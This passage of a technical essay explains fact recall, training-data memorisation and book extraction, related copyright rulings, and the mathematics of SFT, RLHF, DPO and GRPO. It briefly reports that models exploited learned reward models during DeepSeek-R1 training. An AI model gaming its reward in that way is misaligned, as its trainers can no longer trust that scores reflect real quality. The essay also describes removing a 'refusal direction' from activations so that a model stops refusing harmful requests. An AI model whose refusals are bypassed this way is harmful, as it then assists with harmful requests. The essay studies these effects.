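To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each fact from the activations at different points in the biography. In the network that had seen one biography per person, a probe for the employer was correct about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when it became almost perfect. The network had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name. A question that gives only the name doesn't include that text. In the network trained on the most varied biographies, the probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared.

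The comparison also rules out the usual objection to probes, that the probe supplies the answers by itself. The same kind of probe stayed close to chance on one network and was nearly perfect on the other.

Not every fact needs several wordings. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, accuracy improved for the others too. When they mixed questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6% with only one biography per person. This result supports including question-answering data before post-training starts, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3.

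Recall is still a problem in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and tried to separate facts they hadn't stored from facts they had stored but couldn't recall. The strongest models had stored nearly all of the facts tested, yet failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this to 11% or 12%. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of the errors OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made. The models still had particular trouble with rare facts and reversed questions, so the reversal curse has become less severe in practice but hasn't disappeared. The exact percentages depend on the test used to decide whether a model has stored a fact it can't state.

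### Comparing a model before and after post-training

These methods can also show what post-training changes inside a model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their Instruct versions, which had full post-training, and with versions that had only SFT.

One study asked models to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" to pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". The researchers copied activations from the true statement's run into the false one's and mapped the positions and layers where this moved the answer towards "TRUE". In the Llama family, the maps for the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements. One set came from data used in supervised fine-tuning, so the similarity also held for facts included in post-training.

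The high correlations call for some caution. Du and colleagues rounded the maps and set the lower half of the range to zero, which hides small differences. They also tested models on judging statements, not on recalling missing facts. The editing experiments also showed that information can affect the answer in different places from where the weights store it.

Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to preserve the model's ability to use the old representations of facts while adding new ones that the base model can't use.

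They next looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions were very similar in the base and post-trained models. A probe built from the base version of Llama classified the Instruct version's activations about as accurately as a probe built from the Instruct version, with differences of at most 3.8 percentage points on six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's activations flipped its answers about as well as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

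Refusal was different. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction for each model by comparing its activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed that direction from the activations on harmful requests, to prevent refusals, and added it on harmless ones, to cause them. The results for Llama Instruct were:

| Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removing it (%) | Harmless requests refused after adding it (%) |
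|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct model's own | 1 | 100 |
| SFT model's | 36 | 98 |
| Base model's | 95 | 8 |

They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. That is plausible, but part of the poor transfer may come from a bad estimate of the base model's direction. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction reduced this only to 17%. The direction wasn't completely useless, since adding it to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

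Post-training also changes how confident models are in their next token. Du and colleagues checked whether this could be explained by entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that spread out or concentrate the next-token probabilities without changing which token is most likely. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties, so the difference in confidence must have another cause, which the study didn't find.

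## How much of the training text can be recovered from the weights?

A model can store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle without storing any sentence that states it. Recovering the training text is harder, because nearly every word has to be right. Researchers call it extraction when a model's output reproduces a passage it has memorised. Memorisation is a broader term, because the weights may hold a passage that no practical prompt brings out.

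### The 50-token test

In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens from a training document and give the model the first 50 (about 37 words). The model continues by always choosing its most probable next token, and the test succeeds if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

This test can miss passages that a model often reproduces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Meta's Llama 1 13B chose the most probable token at each step, it wrote a slightly different sentence, so it failed the test. When it drew each token at random from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text.

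Newer studies therefore measure that chance directly:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the prefix and the correct tokens before it. One pass over the passage gives all 50 factors, without the need to generate thousands of samples. The product, p, is high only if the model is almost certain of nearly every token. At 90% per token, p is about 0.5%.

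A 50-token passage usually counts as extractable if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A passage at this threshold takes about 10 bits to encode, compared with 150 bits for ordinary text of the same length at 3 bits per token.

### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A model can output a training passage without having memorised it, most simply when the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a published method that searches for a short prompt to draw out a given quotation. The method got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. Its success therefore doesn't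 show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though the model may well have done so.

Their remedy is to run the same test on similar text the model can't have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of Olmo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked its most probable continuation.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced (%) | False-positive rate, from new passages (%) |
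|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54 | 1.84 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74 | 0.04 |

About a quarter of the 10-token matches would therefore be expected from predictable text alone. At 50 tokens, the false-positive rate is based on a single match, and that passage turned out to be in the training data.

The new passages can also set the threshold for p. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a training passage must score higher than the fifth-highest of the 5,000 new ones. With this threshold, and after subtracting the false positives, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the model memorised 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the 10-token ones. Short continuations produce more matches, but each match is weaker evidence of memorisation. A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights, because another prompt might have recovered it.

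Some much higher figures are unreliable by the same standard. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the paper counted any matching run of five words, pooled matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt, and didn't run the same test on unseen books. A writer could produce a five-word match such as "two cups on the table" by coincidence. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine.

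*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* also rejects the opposite view, which it attributes to Morris and colleagues among others, that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation because models can complete texts they never trained on. Studies reporting such completions may have missed near-copies in the training data. Comparing the results with those for unseen text also accounts for what a model can complete without having memorised it.

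### Repetition, size and prefix length

Between 2021 and 2023, Nicholas Carlini, Katherine Lee and others found that models reproduce more training text when the corpus repeats it, when the model is larger and when the prompt is longer. All three patterns reappear in work on whole books, starting with *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025).

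Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data didn't include whole in-copyright books, shows the effect of repetition. In a test on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced text from only four small areas of the book. The reproduced text consisted of widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Phi 4 had probably learned them from other pages.

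Researchers could extract 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 4,324 from the 70-billion-weight version, allowing for small differences in wording. A larger model doesn't always reproduce more of a book, though. At a threshold of 50%, the 12-billion-weight Pythia reproduced slightly more of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did.

Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Longer prefixes made no difference for a novel published after the model's training.

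All these tests prompt the model with real training text, which an attacker may not have. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore treats their results as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and the results of attacks that start without the training text as a loose lower bound.

### Two hundred books

Earlier studies mostly reported averages over random passages. Copyright cases usually concern particular works, so the 2025 study tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 individual books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others had used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest themselves, including popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

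They slid a 100-token window along each book in steps of 10 characters and calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens of each window, would generate the last 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one continuation whose probability is above the chosen threshold. The table gives coverage in percent for two of the books.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 50% |
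|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 43.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covered 96.3% of the first *Harry Potter* book and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. For most of the 200 books, its coverage was under 2%. Models of similar size differed widely on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model. Newer Llama models usually memorised more than older ones of the same size.

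Cooper and colleagues checked for false positives with four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. In one of the novels, even the most predictable passage had only about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

Each window starts with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't mean that a model can write out a book. For *Harry Potter*, however, the researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words and let it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the whole 304-page book, and the researchers helped only at the ends of chapters, by supplying the next heading. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the other books they tested.

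### Nearly exact copies, and copies out of reach

A test for exact matches rejects a copy that differs only in the spacing around a dash. The near-verbatim study therefore added up the probabilities of continuations that needed at most five token changes to match the original. For 10,000 Wikipedia passages and Olmo 2 32B, the share extracted was:

| Method | Exact match (%) | Up to five changes (%) |
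|---|---|---|
| Most probable continuation only | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42 | 2.57 |

The figures in the second row are lower bounds, since the search can miss some continuations. Tests that count only exact matches also miss more in larger models. Also counting near-exact matches added 76 passages of *The Great Gatsby* for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. In four-fifths of the 1,606, the model could not have produced the exact text, because at least one correct token was not among its 40 most probable.

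The 0.1% threshold is also very strict as a test of memorisation. To find a fairer one, Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They removed older quotations from the newer books, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the latest *Hunger Games* novel. They then used the probability of the most predictable 50-token passage left in each newer book as the threshold for the older book. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

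By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Much of this text could not be recovered in practice. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, they could expect to recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% with small changes allowed. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that both meets the measure's threshold and can be generated within a realistic number of attempts.

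The 68.5% figure relies on a comparison with one other book, so its false-positive rate is unknown. It doesn't depend much on the threshold, since a threshold 100,000 times higher still gives 55.6%. A. Feder Cooper led all three studies, which is a bigger reason for caution about this evidence as a whole.

These measurements come from base models. Researchers have also recovered long passages from deployed commercial systems despite their safeguards, according to Cooper.

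### How whole books fit in a limited space

The weights have far too little capacity to store the whole corpus, but a few books would take up very little of that capacity. By the earlier estimates of 3 bits per token and 3.6 bits per weight, *The Great Gatsby* would fill less than a millionth of a 70-billion-weight model's capacity.

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it could reproduce nearly all of *1984*. It is about right to describe the weights as a lossy copy of most books, but a few books can be recovered almost word for word.

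Repetition is the most likely reason why some books can be recovered from the weights and most can't. People quote and repost popular novels all over the web, and the biography experiments showed how much a network's memory depends on the number of exposures. But nobody has counted the copies of each book in Llama's training data, and repetition can't be the whole explanation. Models of similar size that had almost certainly trained on *Harry Potter* memorised very different amounts of it, which suggests that their developers prepared the data or ran the training differently.

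### Do the weights contain copies?

Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued in 2024 that if a model can output memorised text, the text must be encoded in its weights, because "There is nowhere else it could be." They also argued that this encoding meets the definition of a copy in US copyright law. The first claim is most convincing when a short prompt yields a long text, because a few words can't supply the contents of a 304-page novel.

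*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, replies that a model that can reproduce a work doesn't necessarily store it "in a relevant sense". The post points out that memorised text depends on many weights acting together with the model's general language ability, and cites the estimate of 3.6 bits per weight. The point about many weights is sound, and it fits the evidence that facts come from many values added together. The estimate is weaker support, because we can infer little about any one text from a limit on the total.

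Two European courts ruled on versions of this question in November 2025. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over nine song lyrics, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers had asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, without web search. The lyrics had been in the training data, and the answers contained altered versions of them.

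LG München I found for GEMA on most points in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* ("unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model", 2025). According to the headnotes, comparing the original lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts was enough to prove memorisation. PwC's *LG München* adds that the court considered the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

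The court then held that memorisation is a reproduction under German law, because the model holds the work in a fixed physical form from which people can make it perceptible again. It didn't matter that training had broken the lyrics up into parameters rather than storing them in a separate file. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't protect OpenAI, because it covers copies made in preparing a training set but not those that arise in the model during training. It found OpenAI liable for the answers too, because asking such simple questions didn't make users responsible for them.

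The court's factual finding is plausible, though the proof was less strict than the research standard. According to the IPKat post, the court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus, well under the 37 words researchers usually require. However, a prompt that gives only a song's title leaves the model very little to copy from, which supports the finding.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of the model.

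Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article" under the statute, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But she held that an infringing copy must contain or store the work at some point. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes a passage in which she wrote that the weights "are not themselves an infringing copy and they do not store an infringing copy", and described them as the product of patterns learned in training.

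The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty didn't claim Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty argued that the model infringed because making it in the UK would have been unlawful. The English court therefore didn't have to settle a dispute about extracted copies, whereas the Munich court had nine lyrics and the model's versions of them. The London case also concerned an image generator, so its finding is weak evidence about what a language model's weights hold.

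Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells listed an appeal in the Getty case as pending in May 2026. In June 2026, its *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the German case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. In July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered the maker of an AI music generator to stop reproducing several musical works without permission, including for training in the United States.

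When the 200-book study came out, US courts hadn't accepted the argument that a model is itself a derivative work of the books it was trained on. The study's results suggest that the answer could differ from book to book, since Llama 3.1 70B holds nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*. For the same reason, the researchers doubt that authors can bring memorisation claims as a class action.

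## What do the post-training methods do to the model's probabilities?

A base model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, as in the extraction tests. Post-training raises this probability for some answers and lowers it for others. The methods differ in where those answers come from, how a program or a person judges them, and what limits the change in their probabilities.

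### Supervised fine-tuning

For a prompt x and an example answer y, the SFT loss is

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model's probability for a token given everything before it. This is the pretraining loss, summed over the answer's tokens only.

Suppose the example answer starts with "Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, "The" 0.7 and all other tokens a combined 0.1. An SFT step raises the score of "Paris" in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It lowers the score of "The" in proportion to 0.7 and the scores of the other tokens in proportion to a combined 0.1. "The" could have started an equally good answer, but SFT lowers its score because the loss counts only the example's token as correct. If the model already gives that token a probability near 1, the step changes almost nothing. SFT also never shows the model a wrong answer marked as wrong.

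For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, going through them 16 times. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the loss on held-out examples started to rise after the first pass, but further passes still improved people's ratings of the model's answers. The model needed more bits to encode good answers written by people, even as its own answers improved. A likely reason is that it became overconfident. A model that strongly favors one phrasing gives the others very low probability, so it needs many bits to encode them, even if the phrasing it favors is good.

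### Learning a reward from comparisons

People usually find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones. About 40 OpenAI contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which yielded between six and 36 pairs per prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a reward r, and that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

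If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose it 88% of the time.

OpenAI made its reward model from a language model with 6 billion weights by replacing the last layer, which normally scores the next token, with one that outputs a single number. Training minimised the average of −log P for the choices the contractors made, which is a log-loss on choices instead of tokens. Only differences in reward affect this loss, so adding 10 to every reward leaves it unchanged. OpenAI fixed the zero point by giving the contractors' own example answers an average reward of zero.

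The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. When OpenAI trained the reward model on some contractors' choices and tested it on the others', it predicted the held-out contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors it was trained on. This accuracy is close to the limit set by human disagreement, but the reward model is still a noisy estimate of what one group of people likes.

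### Reward minus distance

The noise is one reason not to maximise the reward alone. RLHF instead maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, usually the SFT model, and the average is over answers that the model in training writes. The number β is the price, in reward, of each nat of KL divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The penalty has two purposes, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

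The best possible distribution has an exact formula. For one prompt, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), so the objective is the average over answers of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = −β log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Call its sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

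β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π\*. The ideal model gives each answer its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A prompt has three possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The third answer's probability is multiplied by e², about 7.39, and the others by 1. This gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.739, which add up to 1.639. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is 0.41 nats.

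| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The first answer stays twice as probable as the second throughout, because they have the same reward. With β at 0.5, a model that always gave the third answer would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15. Its net score of −0.15 would be lower than if it hadn't changed. The ideal model gets a reward of 0.45 and a penalty of 0.20, for a net score of 0.25.

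### Answers the starting model never gives

In this solution, an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because multiplying zero by exp(reward/β) gives zero. Very rare answers are also hard to make likely. With β at 0.5, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million needs a reward about 6.9 higher than the rest to reach a probability of one half.

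A language model's last layer never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so any answer is possible, but training rarely samples very unlikely ones. If the model writes 16 answers each time training reaches a prompt, a one-in-a-million answer appears about once in every 62,500 visits to that prompt.

Real training can depart from the ideal solution because the formula assumes each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, but in a network all the probabilities come from the same weights. Suppose training rewards answers to one algebra problem that check the result by substituting it back into the equation. The same weight changes may make checking more probable on other problems, including in answers the model has never written. They may also make some good unsampled answers less probable. Training also takes small steps and draws fresh samples as it goes, so an answer that is too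 rare to appear at first may become common enough to be sampled once its opening steps are more probable. Researchers debating whether reinforcement learning adds abilities disagree about how often this produces something new.

### How InstructGPT was trained on the reward

Choosing a token is a discrete step, so backpropagation can't pass through it from the reward to the weights. OpenAI instead used a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model answers one of 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores the answer, and the training program subtracts a KL penalty at every token. Another network, the value model, estimates the total reward to expect after penalties, given the text so far. Training then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers it for those that led to a worse one, with a limit on how far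 each update can go.

OpenAI noticed that scores on several public benchmarks fell during this stage, so it added a term to the objective for the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text. This term rewards the model for keeping the code length of web text short while the rest of the objective changes how it answers.

### DPO: the same target without a reward model

PPO needs a reward model, a value model, a copy of the starting model and constant sampling. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip most of this by running the formula for the ideal model backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

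r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Any model therefore implies a reward, given by how much more probable it makes each answer than the starting model does. Z is impractical to compute, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. Putting the implied rewards into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

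L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)])

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In the three-answer example, the ideal model's implied rewards are 0.5 × log(0.45/0.10) = 0.75 for the third answer and 0.5 × log(0.37/0.60) = −0.25 for the first. They differ by 1, the same as the true difference in reward.

DPO's updates raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the implied rewards are. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when both implied rewards are zero, and drops to about 0.05 once the preferred answer's implied reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

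In the DPO paper's tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights. The two methods share a target but may not reach the same result in practice. The argument for a shared target holds only if the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices and the comparisons cover the relevant answers, but a typical dataset has only one pair per prompt. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured relative to the starting model. It therefore goes down if the preferred answer's probability halves while the rejected one's falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

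### GRPO: four answers to one prompt

A program can supply the reward for maths and code. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 models, doesn't need PPO's value model because it compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the model writes four solutions that end in 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

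advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right solution and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to their advantages.

| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
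|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Training strongly raises the probability of a rare correct solution and strongly lowers that of a rare wrong one. If all four solutions are right or all four are wrong, the reward provides no signal, so the most useful prompts are those the model sometimes solves. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including those in a pointless detour in a right solution or a correct first step in a wrong one.

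The full objective is the group's average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β KL

where A is the advantage and ρ is the current probability divided by the probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function holds ρ between two limits. With ε at 0.2, training stops pushing up a successful answer once its probability has risen by 20%, until the next round of samples. Implementations often apply this token by token. *WildTrace* (2026), which post-trained a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model to study the detection of training data, used groups of eight answers and allowed slightly larger increases (27.2%) than decreases (20%).

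PPO's value model is often as large as the language model itself, and it must predict the final reward from a partial solution. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out that this is difficult because later steps in a long solution may contradict earlier ones. They compared PPO with GRPO on maths problems, using a 16-billion-weight model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly caught up after tuning. The case for GRPO is therefore mostly that it needs less compute and less tuning.

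### DeepSeek-R1

Guo and colleagues first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, without any SFT. They prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer, and rewarded correct answers and the right format equally. They avoided learned reward models at this stage because they had seen language models exploit them.

Each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the solutions got much longer, although the reward had no term for length.

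This kind of training depends on what the base model already writes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining text contained a lot of maths and code, and therefore many examples of written-out reasoning, which helped the base model produce plausible solutions for training to select from. They add that some web pages in the pretraining text contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have indirectly picked up knowledge from those models.

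The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001), and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the penalty's reference model with the current model. If training reached the ideal solution in each period, each period would multiply the probabilities by exp(reward/β), giving a total factor of exp(n × reward/β) after n periods. Updating the reference this way therefore limits how fast the model can change, but not how far it can eventually move from the starting model.

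R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, the researchers alternated SFT and reinforcement learning. They collected correct R1-Zero solutions, had people and another model rewrite them to be more readable, and used a few thousand for SFT. They then ran GRPO with an added reward for keeping to one language. The second round of SFT used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). The last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

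| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 (%) | IFEval, following precise instructions (%) | ArenaHard, answers compared by a model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | GRPO only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | GRPO with checkable rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
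| R1 | GRPO with checkable and learned rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Each stage mostly raised the scores for what it rewarded. GRPO on checkable problems improved maths by 15 points and hardly affected instruction following, while the final stage brought the largest gain on benchmarks that compare answers. That gain probably overstates the improvement users would notice, because the helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged using the ArenaHard prompt format, which made the training objective similar to the test. The researchers used the learned rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

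Later developers have continued to alternate between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT on successful reasoning, including solutions that the model found in preliminary reinforcement learning runs, followed by more reinforcement learning. The distinction between the two methods is less clear here, because SFT trains the model to imitate some of its own successful solutions.

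### Whose answers, how much signal, how far

| Method | Who writes the answers | Signal | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | people or other models | a target for every token | how long training runs |
| RLHF with PPO | the model in training | one learned score per answer | KL penalty, limited steps |
| DPO | usually an earlier model, before training starts | one choice per pair | β and the starting model in the loss |
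| RLVR with GRPO | the model in training | one automatic check per answer | limited steps, sometimes a KL penalty |

SFT provides a denser signal than RLVR. A 500-token example provides 500 targets, while a checked answer of the same length provides one result, right or wrong. Some newer recipes try to combine the advantages of both through on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger model provides target probabilities for each token. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats it as a third method alongside SFT and RLVR.

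SFT and reinforcement learning also measure the distance to their targets in opposite directions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes SFT as minimising KL(target ‖ π) and reinforcement learning as minimising KL(π ‖ target). SFT therefore heavily penalises the model for giving any example answer a low probability, so the model learns to spread probability over all of them. Reinforcement learning penalises the model for producing answers that have low probability under the target, but it can ignore a good answer that the model never produces.

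In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with the same prompts for SFT and for GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. On the science questions, they also tried two other methods. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other trained on outside answers, both right and wrong, and behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than whether training includes wrong ones. Models that shifted less also forgot less of their older skills.

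Training a model on its own samples helps keep it close to where it started. In the earlier example, three answers had probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the second and third are both right, and training keeps only the right samples, the probabilities become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a distribution that is always right. A set of SFT examples containing only the third answer pulls the model towards 0, 0 and 1, which has a divergence of 2.30 nats and is no more accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards finds the closest solution, but under conditions that real networks meet only roughly.

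*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) took maths solutions written by two RLVR-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared each version's probabilities at every token position with the base model's. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for one version and 98% for the other. An SFT version of the same base model differed at many more positions. Where RLVR clearly changed the probabilities, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, as the reweighting formula would suggest.

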